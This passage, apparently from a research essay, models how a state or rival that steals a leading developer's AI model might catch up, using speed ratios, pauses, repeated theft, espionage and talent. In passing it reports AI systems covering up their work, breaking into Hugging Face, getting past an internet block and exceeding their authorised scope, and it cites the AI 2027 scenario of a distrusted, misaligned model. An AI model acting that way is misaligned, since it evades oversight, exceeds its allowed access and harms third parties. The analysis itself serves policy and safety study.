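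OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave misaligned models as the reason for slowing down. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, he said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". A thief whose own next models had the same problem would have to fix them or trust them less.

All of this evidence comes from individual incidents. Nobody has published a comparison of research speed with and without monitoring. Anthropic found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts of its coding tool. Wasteful behaviour such as the repeated experiments may be much more common, but Anthropic gives no rate for it. The incidents make it likely that a sensible thief would keep some monitoring and alignment work, but they don't show that safety work as a whole speeds up research, and OpenAI says its new requirements slow its releases.

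### The effect on the speed ratio

The table starts with the earlier speed ratios between OpenAI and a Chinese project that has two-thirds of China's chips, then adds the savings from skipping safety work. It assumes that the thief skips all safety work and loses nothing by doing so, which favours the thief.

| What the thief saves | Speed ratio if λ = 1 | Speed ratio if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.81–1.15 | 0.90–1.07 |
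| 2% (Alexander) | 0.83–1.17 | 0.91–1.08 |
| 7% (Dean, late 2027) | 0.87–1.23 | 0.93–1.11 |
| 24% (OpenAI's monitoring on all research, plus alignment) | 1.00–1.43 | 1.00–1.19 |
| 24%, and a 14-day wait while research speed doubles every two months | 1.18–1.67 | 1.18–1.40 |

A saving of 2% or 7% changes little. A thief that started three months behind and was otherwise as fast as its victim would need about 43 months to catch up if skipping safety work made it 7% faster, and about a year if it made it 24% faster. To win the earlier twelve-month race, it must be more than 1.33 times as fast as its victim, which happens only at the high end of the last two rows.

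The thief gets the saving in the bottom row only if the victim applies expensive monitoring to all its research and keeps to the two-week wait while AI progress is accelerating sharply. The victim could drop either precaution once it learned of the theft. The thief would also have to run many automated researchers without monitors and lose almost nothing to their mistakes. A saving of 5–10% seems more reasonable for a victim that takes safety about as seriously as the leading American developers did in late 2026. The saving would be larger if the law required the victim to wait a long time before internal use and the thief's country had no such rule.

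## Allow for a victim that slows down

A thief gains far more if the victim stops its own research than it does by skipping safety work, which on most assumptions makes it only a few percent faster. In the earlier calculations the victim kept working, so a thief with less research compute fell further behind every month. If the victim stops, any thief that keeps working eventually catches up, however few chips it has.

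### How long the victim would have to stop

Suppose the victim stops all research on the day the thief gets the stolen model running. The thief has d months of the victim's work to cover and does ρ months of it per month, so it catches up after d ÷ ρ months. If the starting gap d is two months and the speed ratio ρ is 0.9, that takes 2.2 months. If ρ is 0.5, it takes four months.

The victim can resume work, though. If a victim with a two-month lead pauses for six months, a thief working at half its speed will be one month ahead when the pause ends, and the victim will catch up two months later. A thief working at 0.9 times its speed will be 3.4 months ahead, and the victim will need almost three years to catch up.

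In a race with a finish line, the thief arrives first if the victim pauses for more than N ÷ ρ − (N − d) months, where N is the distance from the stolen version to the decisive capability. The table applies this formula to the earlier race, in which N is twelve months and the thief starts three months behind. Each side's compute stays constant.

| Speed ratio | Pause after which the thief draws level | Pause after which the thief finishes first |
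|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15 months | 51 months |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 15 months |
| 0.7 | 4.3 months | 8.1 months |
| 0.9 | 3.3 months | 4.3 months |

A victim can therefore pause for a long time and still stay ahead of a thief with half its speed, but only briefly if the thief is nearly as fast. After allowing for the chips that serve OpenAI's customers, a merged Chinese project had a speed ratio of 0.81 or more at λ = 1. At 0.81, a pause of just under six months would be enough for the thief to win.

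The timing of a pause also matters. If compute on both sides grows fourfold a year and λ = 1, research output doubles every six months, so a six-week pause loses the victim twice as much work as the same pause taken six months earlier. A victim that plans to pause therefore loses the least work by doing so early, but that is also when it knows the least about the dangers it is pausing to address.

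Most real slowdowns are partial. If the victim continues at a fraction s of its full speed, the thief catches up after d ÷ (ρ − s) months, and never does if s is greater than ρ. A victim that has slowed down in this sense can still be moving faster than ever. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that a deliberately "paced" form of automated AI research might still improve models much faster than today. Suppose automation would let a developer go five times as fast as it does now, but it limits itself to twice as fast, which is 40% of its full speed. A thief with a speed ratio of 0.5 that accepts no limit would take 30 months to close a three-month gap.

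### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

Both companies interrupted some of their work during 2026, and the interruptions differed in how much research they stopped.

- OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.
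- On 20 September a research model got past a misconfigured internet block, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October but announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the length at 11 days.
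- *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.
- Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.
- Anthropic later put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January at the earliest.

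NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the September incident to 2 September, probably in error, since 11 days before 1 October is 20 September. It is more exact about the scope, reporting that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and the internal use of frontier models. This was the fullest stop of the year, because researchers could neither use their best models nor train new ones.

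By early December, both of OpenAI's training pauses had ended, but Anthropic's delay was still in effect. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up some of the lost time, but by no means all. He also said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January.

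Nobody outside Anthropic can check this delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original date and the new one. But Anthropic had already told investors in October, in its prospectus, that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the post accepts that Anthropic did move something. This matters for a theft because a rival can't confirm a pause either, and so has little reason to pause in response.

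### Whether a rival gained

Both companies say that slowing down hurts them competitively. OpenAI said on 30 November that the September pause had done it real competitive harm, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Chinese developers don't seem to have benefited from the pauses. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). This is weak evidence. The pauses lasted weeks, while estimates of the Chinese lag differ by months, so a small gain would not show.

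Other American companies were better placed to gain. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's stop, but it must have trained the model before then. The clearest admitted loss is Anthropic's own, and it came from delaying a release rather than research. The Tech Trenches post quotes Amodei as writing in October that holding Claude Mythos back from February to June had probably cost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

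None of the pauses would have been long enough for a typical thief to overtake its victim. If OpenAI had stopped all its research for two weeks in August and 11 days in September, a merged Chinese project working at 0.81 to 1.15 times its speed would have done 0.7 to 0.9 months of OpenAI's work. If Anthropic had stopped for six weeks, the same project would have done 1.2 to 1.8 months of Anthropic's work. Neither amount would close a three-month gap, and both are overestimates because much of the companies' research continued. But a thief only a few weeks behind, such as a large domestic rival, could have passed either company while its research was paused.

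### When a government sets the pace

A government can slow the release of models or the research behind them, but only slowing the research directly helps a thief. In August the White House was planning to vet frontier models before wide release. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared this plan to the caution flag in motor racing, which requires drivers to slow down and forbids overtaking. The comparison doesn't hold for a thief, who would not follow the government's rules.

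ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines both kinds of slowdown and finds them less dangerous than most people assume. Chinese developers learn a lot from American models after release, by distilling them and by copying methods that American companies have already proved. If this is worth about six months of progress, and American companies hold each model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers get that help six months later and the gap may hardly change.

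Limits on compute would shorten the American lead more. ChinaTalk uses an IFP estimate that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers recover about half of that through distillation. Since 16 is four doublings, the estimate implies that halving American compute would shorten the lead by about 3.3 months. ChinaTalk concludes that such restrictions would remove a sizable part of the lead but probably not all of it.

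The argument doesn't carry over to the period after a theft. A thief already has the victim's best model, even if the victim never released it, so holding back releases doesn't deprive it of anything. A state that merged its chips would also face a compute ratio of about two against the leading developer, far below 16. The lead has shrunk too. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. With a six-month lead, they could stop for 12 months before a rival at half their speed caught up. If a theft cut the lead to three months, they could stop for six.

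Amodei's case for slowing down depends on having some lead to give up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he wrote that AI had begun to improve itself across the industry. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in the companies, coordinating the pace of progress between companies, and cooperating globally, and he committed Anthropic to the first at once. In a second essay on 30 November, he asked Congress for a law, because voluntary measures would not bind everyone. The law could cap the compute that companies use to make models more capable, or it could forbid them to train or deploy models above a given level of capability until they had matching safeguards. He prefers the second version, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a fuller Chinese version of the same report.

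He opposes a complete stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. So he wants a slowdown small enough that the US keeps its lead. A theft would remove that lead, which also explains why he gave protecting Anthropic's weights as a main reason for the six-week delay.

Opponents of a slowdown in Washington see the same race as a reason not to slow down. President Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to win rules that would protect it from competitors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also rejects a slowdown, though his company earns less if developers build less. Rivals that agreed to slow down together might also be forming a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement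 would be lawful. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and reports growing calls for restrictions.

A detected theft would probably strengthen the opponents of a pause. Officials who had just learned that a hostile state was three months behind would be more likely to tell the victim to hurry than to stop. A thief is therefore most plausibly able to overtake the victim through a government-ordered pause when the order came first and nobody has noticed the theft.

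### Locking down after the theft

The victim may also slow itself down by trying to prevent another theft. In *AI 2027*, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and demands that everyone who works on its models obtain a security clearance within two months. Most employees get one in time. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views and, for fear of leaks, people sympathetic to AI safety. One spy still gets through. *AI 2027* describes the loss of staff as slowing OpenBrain only somewhat, because AI already does so much of the work.

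That judgement depends on when the theft happens. By June 2027 in the story, removing all the human researchers would halve OpenBrain's speed. The same measures would slow a company much more if its models mostly assisted people, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's did in late 2026. In its defence of the scenario, AI Futures Project warned that many researchers would quit if a government isolated them on a secure military base and banned their phones.

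Whitfill and colleagues give labour a weight of 0.67, which allows a rough estimate of how much the victim would slow down if it lost researchers. If a fifth of them left, its algorithms would improve about 14% more slowly, and a thief's speed ratio would rise from 0.5 to 0.58. If half left, the victim would slow by 37% and the ratio would reach 0.8. A thief that began at 0.9 would become faster than the victim in either case. These figures assume that the people who leave are of average ability and that nobody replaces them, but the best researchers can most easily find other work.

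Staff kept in separate compartments would also share fewer ideas, which the formula doesn't account for. Some of the victim's losses would be temporary, however. If work ran at half speed for two months while staff got clearances, the victim would lose one month of work, whereas a ban on talking to colleagues would slow research for as long as it stayed in place.

Leading companies have already changed how they work to tighten security. OpenAI now bars internet access for frontier training, and Anthropic trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make their weights harder to steal. Security also burdens the thief. DeepCent cuts its largest site off from outside networks and divides its staff into closed groups, which helps it withstand the American retaliation just after the theft.

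If sabotage slows the thief by a fraction a and the victim by a fraction b, the speed ratio becomes ρ × (1 − a) ÷ (1 − b). In the story's slowdown ending, American attacks and the fear of them slow DeepCent by about 25% in December 2027, partly because it has to test each dataset many times in case someone has corrupted it. By February 2028 they slow it by 40%. OpenBrain loses less speed to sabotage than DeepCent does, so sabotage offsets part of the advantage OpenBrain gives up by slowing down.

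### The slowdown ending of AI 2027

AI 2027 splits into two endings in October 2027, when OpenBrain must decide whether to stop using Agent-4, which its safety team distrusts. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain gives up Agent-4 and builds a replacement, Safer-1, from Agent-2's pretraining. Safer-1 is weaker, but it reasons in text that people can read.

In *AI 2027*, the decision has cost OpenBrain its lead by December, and the two companies' models are about equally capable. This roughly fits the arithmetic. At half of OpenBrain's speed, DeepCent needs four months to cover a two-month gap, so in December its model should still be less capable than October's Agent-4. OpenBrain's model is also less capable, because the company has gone back to an older one, and Safer-2 does not match October's Agent-4 until January. A victim that abandons its newest model loses both the work that went into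 it and the time spent replacing it.

DeepCent catches up with OpenBrain, then falls behind again. The American government has used the Defense Production Act to merge rival companies' chips into OpenBrain's project, which now has five times DeepCent's compute. AI does all the research on both sides, so DeepCent can't make up for its smaller compute with a few brilliant people. By February 2028 OpenBrain's progress multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150, and in April OpenBrain has a superintelligent model.

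DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned in the same way. It can't slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts a quick fix that its experts hope will work. China wants the two countries to slow down together, but the diplomats fail to agree because neither side trusts the other to comply.

The victim recovers because it has a large reserve of compute that the thief can't match, and because its government is willing to use that reserve. Without the merger, OpenBrain would have had twice DeepCent's compute and would probably still have regained the lead, but more slowly. If the two had had equal compute, slowing down for the same few months might have lost OpenBrain the lead for good. AI 2027 treats slowing down as the better choice in October but says that the ending as a whole is not a recommendation.

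### Losing the room to slow down

A theft can do harm by affecting how cautious the victim is, even when the thief has no real prospect of overtaking it. A participant in an online discussion imagined a developer whose model can automate 90% of AI research. Working at full speed, the developer needs four months to train a much better model and four more to reach something close to superintelligence. A rival steals the weights but has a fifth of the compute, so each step takes it 20 months. The developer would finish in month 8 and the rival in month 40, so the developer could pause for almost 32 months and still finish first.

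But neither side knows these numbers. The developer thinks each of its own steps will take 2 to 8 months and each of the rival's could take 5 to 80. The rival estimates 1 to 16 months per step for the developer and 10 to 40 for itself. Because the ranges overlap, both sides can believe that the rival might win, and both may rush. Neither can verify a promise from the other to spend half its compute on safety.

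Without the theft, the rival would have needed 12 to 24 months to build a comparable model. The developer could have counted on 17 months (12 plus 5) to do eight months' work. It could have given more than half its compute to safety and used the rest of the time to negotiate. After the theft, it can count on only 5 months, and the work takes eight even at full speed.

The five-month figure covers only one of the rival's two steps. Counting both would give 10 months after the theft and 22 without it, so the theft still shortens the total by 12 months.

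The fear is also somewhat exaggerated, because much of the uncertainty is shared. If a step is easy enough for the rival to finish in five months, the developer should finish it in one. The order of arrival is uncertain because the two sides' relative speeds are uncertain. At λ = 0.5, a rival with a fifth of the compute takes about nine months per step and finishes in month 18. A merged Chinese project with half the developer's compute would finish in month 16 even at λ = 1. In those cases the developer has 8 to 10 months to spare, and an error about the rival's chips could use up most of that time.

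A mutual slowdown would remove the problem, but it is difficult without trust. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan for the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown" that would spread development over many years. Clark describes *Racing to Ruin*, a model by researchers at MIT and Columbia in which two firms risk a disaster that would end both. Each prefers to stop only after confirming that the other has stopped. When trust is low, they race until the disaster happens. At middling levels of trust, better monitoring can make things worse, because each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop. A developer that has just been robbed by a state that hides its project starts with little trust and poor monitoring.

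AI Futures Project doubts that the United States could slow down enough alone. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead. He favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

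In the twelve-month race, that slowest safe speed is just above three-quarters of ρ. If the thief works at 50% of the victim's full speed, the victim could work at 38% of its full speed and still arrive first. If the thief works at 90%, the victim would need 68%. A victim that can't tell which thief it faces has to plan for the faster one. If the thief turns out to be slower, the victim has taken about 4 extra months when it could safely have taken almost 15.

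## Allow for repeated theft and for better ideas

The result that a thief with fewer chips keeps falling behind assumes that the thief steals only once and has no ideas the victim lacks. In practice, it could steal again whenever it fell too far behind, or find better ways to build models than the victim has.

### Stealing again

Each new theft cuts the thief's lag back to the time it takes to get the victim's newer model running. Suppose this takes two months and the thief works at half the victim's speed. Its lag grows from two months to five over half a year, and another theft cuts it back to two. If it steals every three months, its lag stays between 2 and 3.5 months. The lag never drops below two months, because the thief can copy only what the victim already has. Even if it stole the decisive model, it would have that model running two months after the victim did.

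So repeated theft can't put the thief ahead, but it limits how far ahead the victim can get, whatever the difference in chips. It also lets the thief catch up sooner if the victim pauses. At a speed ratio of 0.8, a thief two months behind catches up if the victim pauses for two and a half months. If the thief had last stolen a model a year ago, it would be 4.4 months behind and would need a pause of five and a half months.

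Stealing again is worthwhile only if the thief's lag is longer than the gap the new theft would leave. In AI 2027, OpenBrain ensures that copying its next model would take more than three months. If getting the model running took another month, DeepCent would start more than four months behind. By the earlier arithmetic, DeepCent's lag reaches four months only in September 2027, so a second theft before then would not reduce it.

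The scenario has China steal only once, which now looks less likely than repeated theft. One of the authors has since called it very plausible that China would also take Agent-3 or Agent-4. A researcher who commented on a draft guessed that China would steal again, because models were getting smaller and OpenBrain's defence relies on their large size. He thought a single theft was still possible. There are few chances to repeat one, because OpenBrain builds only three main models before its security reaches the highest level, and progress is too fast for many operations that each take months.

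### One theft, then a secure laboratory

In another scenario, from an online discussion, a company with weak security, acting mainly for commercial reasons, builds a model that speeds up AI research tenfold. China steals it immediately, and the US government then secures the company. Later models are safe from theft, but China's research is now so fast that, to stay ahead, the United States races towards AI far beyond human ability. The participant who proposed the scenario thought that the United States would have had a larger lead and a better negotiating position if the security had been ready earlier.

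In the example above, the thief was five months behind after half a year. If the victim's progress multiplier stays at 10, that gap equals about four years of algorithmic progress at the old pace. The lockdown therefore preserves the victim's lead, though the victim may not know this and may rush anyway. Another participant doubted that security helps at all, because a country that expects rivals to copy its models almost at once has less reason to sprint. That deterrent might work if thefts were frequent and everyone knew about them, but relying on it would be risky.

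### When secrets flow only one way

A thief can keep learning the victim's methods after it loses access to the weights, since secrets are harder to protect than weights. It then has both sides' discoveries, while the victim has only its own. This is the strongest argument that a thief and its victim are not in equal positions even when they have equal access to a model. With a good enough source inside the victim's company, a thief could in principle overtake the victim despite having fewer chips.

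A formula shows how good the source has to be for the thief to catch up. Let f be the share of the victim's new work that reaches the thief, u the share of the thief's own work that adds something to what it steals, and ρ the thief's research speed divided by the victim's. For every month of the victim's work, the thief's algorithms advance by f + u × ρ months, so the thief gains on the victim only if this sum is above 1. The table shows how long a thief working at half the victim's speed takes to catch up from three months behind.

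| Share of the victim's work that leaks | If all the thief's own work is new | If half of it is new |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 months | 12 months |
| 90% | 7.5 months | 20 months |
| 75% | 12 months | never |
| 50% | never | never |

A thief working at half the victim's speed needs most of the victim's discoveries for many months. To win the earlier twelve-month race, even on the most favourable assumptions, it would need the leak to last at least seven and a half of the nine months the victim takes to finish. In AI 2027, the last spy loses access about six months after the theft. A thief nearly as fast as the victim needs fewer leaked discoveries. At a speed ratio of 0.9, if half its work is new, it gains ground when more than 55% of the victim's discoveries leak, although at 75% it still needs 15 months to catch up.

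The formula overstates how well the thief would do because it adds up discoveries as if they were all compatible. An improvement to one model design may not work in another, and the thief has to use compute to find out.

The thief also has to keep its own discoveries from reaching the developer. AI Futures Project describes algorithmic secrets as leaky in every direction. Companies learn from their rivals' models and papers and hire away their researchers, and the United States and China take ideas from each other. To prevent such leaks, a thief would have to stop publishing, hold on to its staff and keep out foreign spies. A secret national project might manage most of this, but Chinese developers now publish a lot of their work.

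### Twenty years of East German espionage

The best historical evidence on a long one-way flow of stolen information comes from the Cold War. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2017), Glitz and Meyersson used a surviving database of 189,725 items that informants in the West passed to East Germany's security ministry, the Stasi, between 1970 and 1989. They matched the items to industries and found that the productivity gap between West and East Germany narrowed more in industries that received more information.

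Espionage narrowed East Germany's productivity gap with West Germany only modestly overall. In 1989, West German productivity was on average 189% higher, and the gap would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without the espionage. The effect was much larger in electronics, where the gap was 416% but would have been 562%. In the published version of the paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate a larger overall effect, with East German productivity 13.3% lower relative to West Germany's had there been no espionage. On either estimate, East Germany was still far behind after twenty years.

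A relatively small number of high-quality items produced most of the gains, and the gains were largest in industries already close to the West German level. This suggests that theft could still help a thief that is nearly level with its victim. But espionage also tended to crowd out East Germany's own research. In the formula above, that lowers u × ρ, the only part that can put a thief ahead of its victim. The comparison is loose, since East Germany had a planned economy under a trade embargo, and automated researchers might put stolen methods to use much faster than East German factories did.

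### Three ways to make up for fewer chips

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a developer can compete with a leader that has ten times its compute. The smaller developer can invent better algorithms and improve its data faster than the leader, copy the leader's innovations, or distil the leader's models. Only faster invention can take it past the leader, but the other two help it catch up, which may make overtaking easier later. Each method narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller developer more than the leader.

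Stealing weights and secrets is an extreme form of copying, so the thief has already gained most of what copying can offer and needs new ideas of its own to get ahead.

Epoch AI doubts that smaller developers invent faster. Scarcity pushes them to use compute efficiently and try risky ideas, and their failed experiments cost less. But developers spend most of their compute budgets on experiments, so those with more chips can test more ideas. Some innovations, such as the Transformer (the design behind modern language models), also give larger gains at larger scales. And the richest companies can hire the best people. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs.

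Epoch considers it rare for an original software innovation to make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may be an exception, but OpenAI, which invented them, had plenty of chips. Copying a new method doesn't close the gap either, because a developer still has to train a model that uses it, which might take three months. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so other companies' ideas have not removed the need for that spending. Distillation may reduce the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Epoch says that its evidence is limited and doesn't rule out a developer with far less compute taking the lead.

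The tenfold gap is between ordinary Chinese companies and the American leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A merged national project would need a much smaller advantage in ideas. The next table shows how many times more progress the thief would have to get from the same research compute.

| Thief's research compute (victim = 1) | To match the victim's speed, λ = 1 | To match it, λ = 0.5 | To win the twelve-month race, λ = 1 | To win it, λ = 0.5 |
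|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.2 | 13.3 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

A thief with nine-tenths of the victim's research compute could match the victim's speed if its research were only 5–11% more productive, but it would need to be 40–50% more productive to win the race. A merged Chinese project might have roughly that share of OpenAI's research compute while OpenAI uses some of its compute to serve customers. Epoch's argument is therefore much more convincing for ruling out a small company than a state.

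### Whether talent could make the difference

China has four times as many people as the United States and graduates twice as many science and engineering PhDs, although the United States recruits researchers from all over the world. AI Futures Project assumes, for the sake of argument, that China ends up with two to four times as much talent. The group thinks this would hardly matter, because researchers spend much of their time waiting for compute to test their ideas. In its model, a thousand times as many researchers, each as productive as the best people in the field, make progress only 25 times as fast. It also says that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff.

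But a 25-fold gain from a thousandfold increase implies a labour weight of about 0.47, if the weight stays constant. Twice the talent would then make research 1.4 times as fast, and four times the talent 1.9 times as fast. The next table compares this estimate with estimates from two other methods. For each, it gives the speed-up with compute unchanged and the talent advantage needed to offset having half the victim's compute.

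| Basis for the weight | Weight on labour | Speed-up from 2x talent | Speed-up from 4x talent | Talent needed to offset half the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's spending | 0.14 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 64x |
| A thousandfold increase giving 25x | 0.47 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.2x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 0.67 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.4x |

The top row probably understates the role of talent, since much of OpenAI's compute serves customers. The middle row may overstate it, because the thousand-fold increase was in researchers of the highest quality. Even so, a two- to fourfold advantage could still matter to a thief with half the victim's chips.

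The group's conclusion is more likely to hold once models can do the research themselves. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one frontier developer's compute could then run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas leading companies employ thousands. Having two to four times as many people would add almost nothing to that workforce, whose size would depend on chips. Human talent matters more while models only assist with research. Cunningham and colleagues note that a shortage of human labour could hold back progress if agents can do only some parts of the research.

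### How far experiments limit research

All of these weights are based on the assumption that researchers and compute can replace each other to a moderate degree. If they can't, extra talent is useless without extra chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Whitfill and Wu, estimates the elasticity of substitution between them, which is zero when two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions and above 1 when one can readily replace the other. The estimate uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and is based on how the companies shifted between staff and chips as salaries rose and compute got cheaper.

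They got 2.58 when they counted raw compute, and about zero when they counted the number of near-frontier experiments the compute could run. If both inputs start with equal weight, a thief with half the victim's compute and twice its talent would work about 1.15 times as fast as the victim at 2.58. At zero, it would work at half the victim's speed, however good its researchers were.

The data don't show which of these is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if that ratio changed a lot. A year later, Chan and colleagues, who include senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, still called the evidence on compute mixed. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the largest scale, but they can already extrapolate from very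 small ones and might get better at it.

A better method of extrapolating from small experiments would help a thief with few chips, if the thief found it and the victim didn't. It is one of the few ideas that would directly reduce the value of the victim's compute.

### Smaller developers that came close

DeepSeek is the usual example of a small developer challenging a large one. Epoch AI estimates that its R1 model used about a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative. R1 followed OpenAI's breakthrough and came close to o1 on some benchmarks, but did not overtake it. Early reports put DeepSeek's training budget at $6 million, while a later analysis cited by AI Futures Project put the real cost closer to $1.6 billion.

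A small academic team came similarly close in biology. Within seven months of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, the team had built RoseTTAFold with about half the compute. It scored 80.3% on a standard measure, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

Anthropic is a better case of a smaller developer taking the lead. It had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, and its chief executive claimed a lead of several months for Claude Mythos in early 2026. But Anthropic gave a larger share of its compute to research, so on the earlier figures it had about 70–90% as much research compute as OpenAI. The case shows that a developer can overcome a modest compute deficit, at least for a few months, but it is little evidence about larger deficits.

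### When a laggard can pass a leader

Economists have studied overtaking in patent races, where the first firm to make a discovery takes the whole prize. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues worked out when a trailing firm can "leapfrog" the leader, that is, get ahead in accumulated progress and become the favourite to win.

In their simplest model, a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience, and every firm gains experience at the same rate. The follower might still win by luck, but it can never become the favourite. If the prize is too small for two firms to profit from the race, the follower gives up at once, however small the leader's head start.

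Leapfrogging becomes possible when firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay. In each period, a firm can move one step, or two steps at more than twice the cost. A leader moving one step at a time can lose a one-step lead before it notices that its rival has sped up. A firm two or more steps behind drops out. The chance of leapfrogging shrinks to zero as the delay does.

A theft could bring a laggard from many steps behind the leader to within one step, and a secret project would create the delay. But the leader is vulnerable in this model only because it chooses not to go at full speed. A victim makes the same choice when it uses chips for customers or delays its models for safety. The model also assumes the follower can go as fast as the leader, but a thief with fewer chips may not be able to. And a state wouldn't drop out just because the race had become unprofitable.

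A thief could also leapfrog the victim by luck. If research has to pass through stages, a firm that is behind can happen to finish one stage first, which makes it the more likely winner of the next. Suppose the chance of a breakthrough is proportional to research speed and both sides start looking for it at the same time. A thief working at half the victim's speed would find it first one time in three, and a thief working at a tenth of the speed would find it first one time in eleven.

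To put the thief in the lead, the breakthrough must also be worth more than the thief's lag. If the thief is three months behind and finds something worth five months of the victim's work, it leads by two months. The victim works twice as fast, so it catches up four months later even if it never learns the idea. To win the twelve-month race at half speed, the thief would need breakthroughs worth more than seven and a half months of the victim's work and would have to keep them secret until the end.

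## Put the estimates together in worked cases

The estimates so far mostly change one thing about the race at a time. The five cases below combine them, using the earlier arithmetic for two sides with the same model. All five use the same twelve-month race as before, with a three-month starting gap and λ = 1, and measure work in months at the victim's original speed.

In the basic case, a Chinese project steals OpenAI's automated researchers at the end of 2026. On the lower projection, China has 3.5 million H100e. The higher projection of 5 million seems optimistic for a country that gets so few of the newest chips. The project gathers two-thirds of the 3.5 million and puts 90% of those into research, or 2.1 million. OpenAI has a projected 5.2 million and puts half into research, or 2.6 million.

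### Five cases

| Case | Thief's research compute (H100e) | Victim's research compute (H100e) | Speed ratio | Starting gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project robs a commercial leader | 2.1 million | 2.6 million | 0.81 | 3 months | Thief never draws level. Victim finishes in month 9, thief in month 14.9 |
| Same theft, but the victim moves to 80% research | 2.1 million | 4.2 million | 0.50 | 3 months | Thief never draws level. Victim finishes in month 5.6, thief in month 14.9 |
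| Same theft, but the victim's government doubles its chips and puts the new ones into research | 2.1 million | 7.8 million | 0.27 | 3 months | Thief never draws level. Victim finishes in month 3, thief in month 14.9 |
| Same theft, but the victim stops research for six months | 2.1 million | none, then 2.6 million | 0.81 | 3 months | Thief draws level after 3.7 months and finishes in month 14.9, victim in month 15 |
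| Domestic rival with twice the victim's compute | 1.7 million | 0.87 million | 1.95 | 3 months | Thief draws level after 3.1 months and finishes in month 6.1, victim in month 9 |

The Chinese project works at the same speed in all four of its cases, so only the victim's choices change the result. Finishing in month 3 is unrealistically quick, because connecting the extra chips and training a new model would take months, but the victim has almost a year to spare.

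The domestic rival has all of Google's running chips and steals from a company of OpenAI's size. The case uses figures for the end of 2025 and assumes that both companies put half their compute into research. The rival wins only if it takes chips away from cloud customers and its other products. With only the million or so H100e that Google DeepMind seems to use for research, the ratio would be about 1.15. The rival would then need 20 months to catch up, and it would finish the race more than a month after its victim.

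At λ = 0.5 the winner of each case stays the same, but the thief's margin over the paused victim grows from about four days to seven weeks. The domestic rival's margin shrinks from nearly three months to less than two weeks.

### Changing one input at a time

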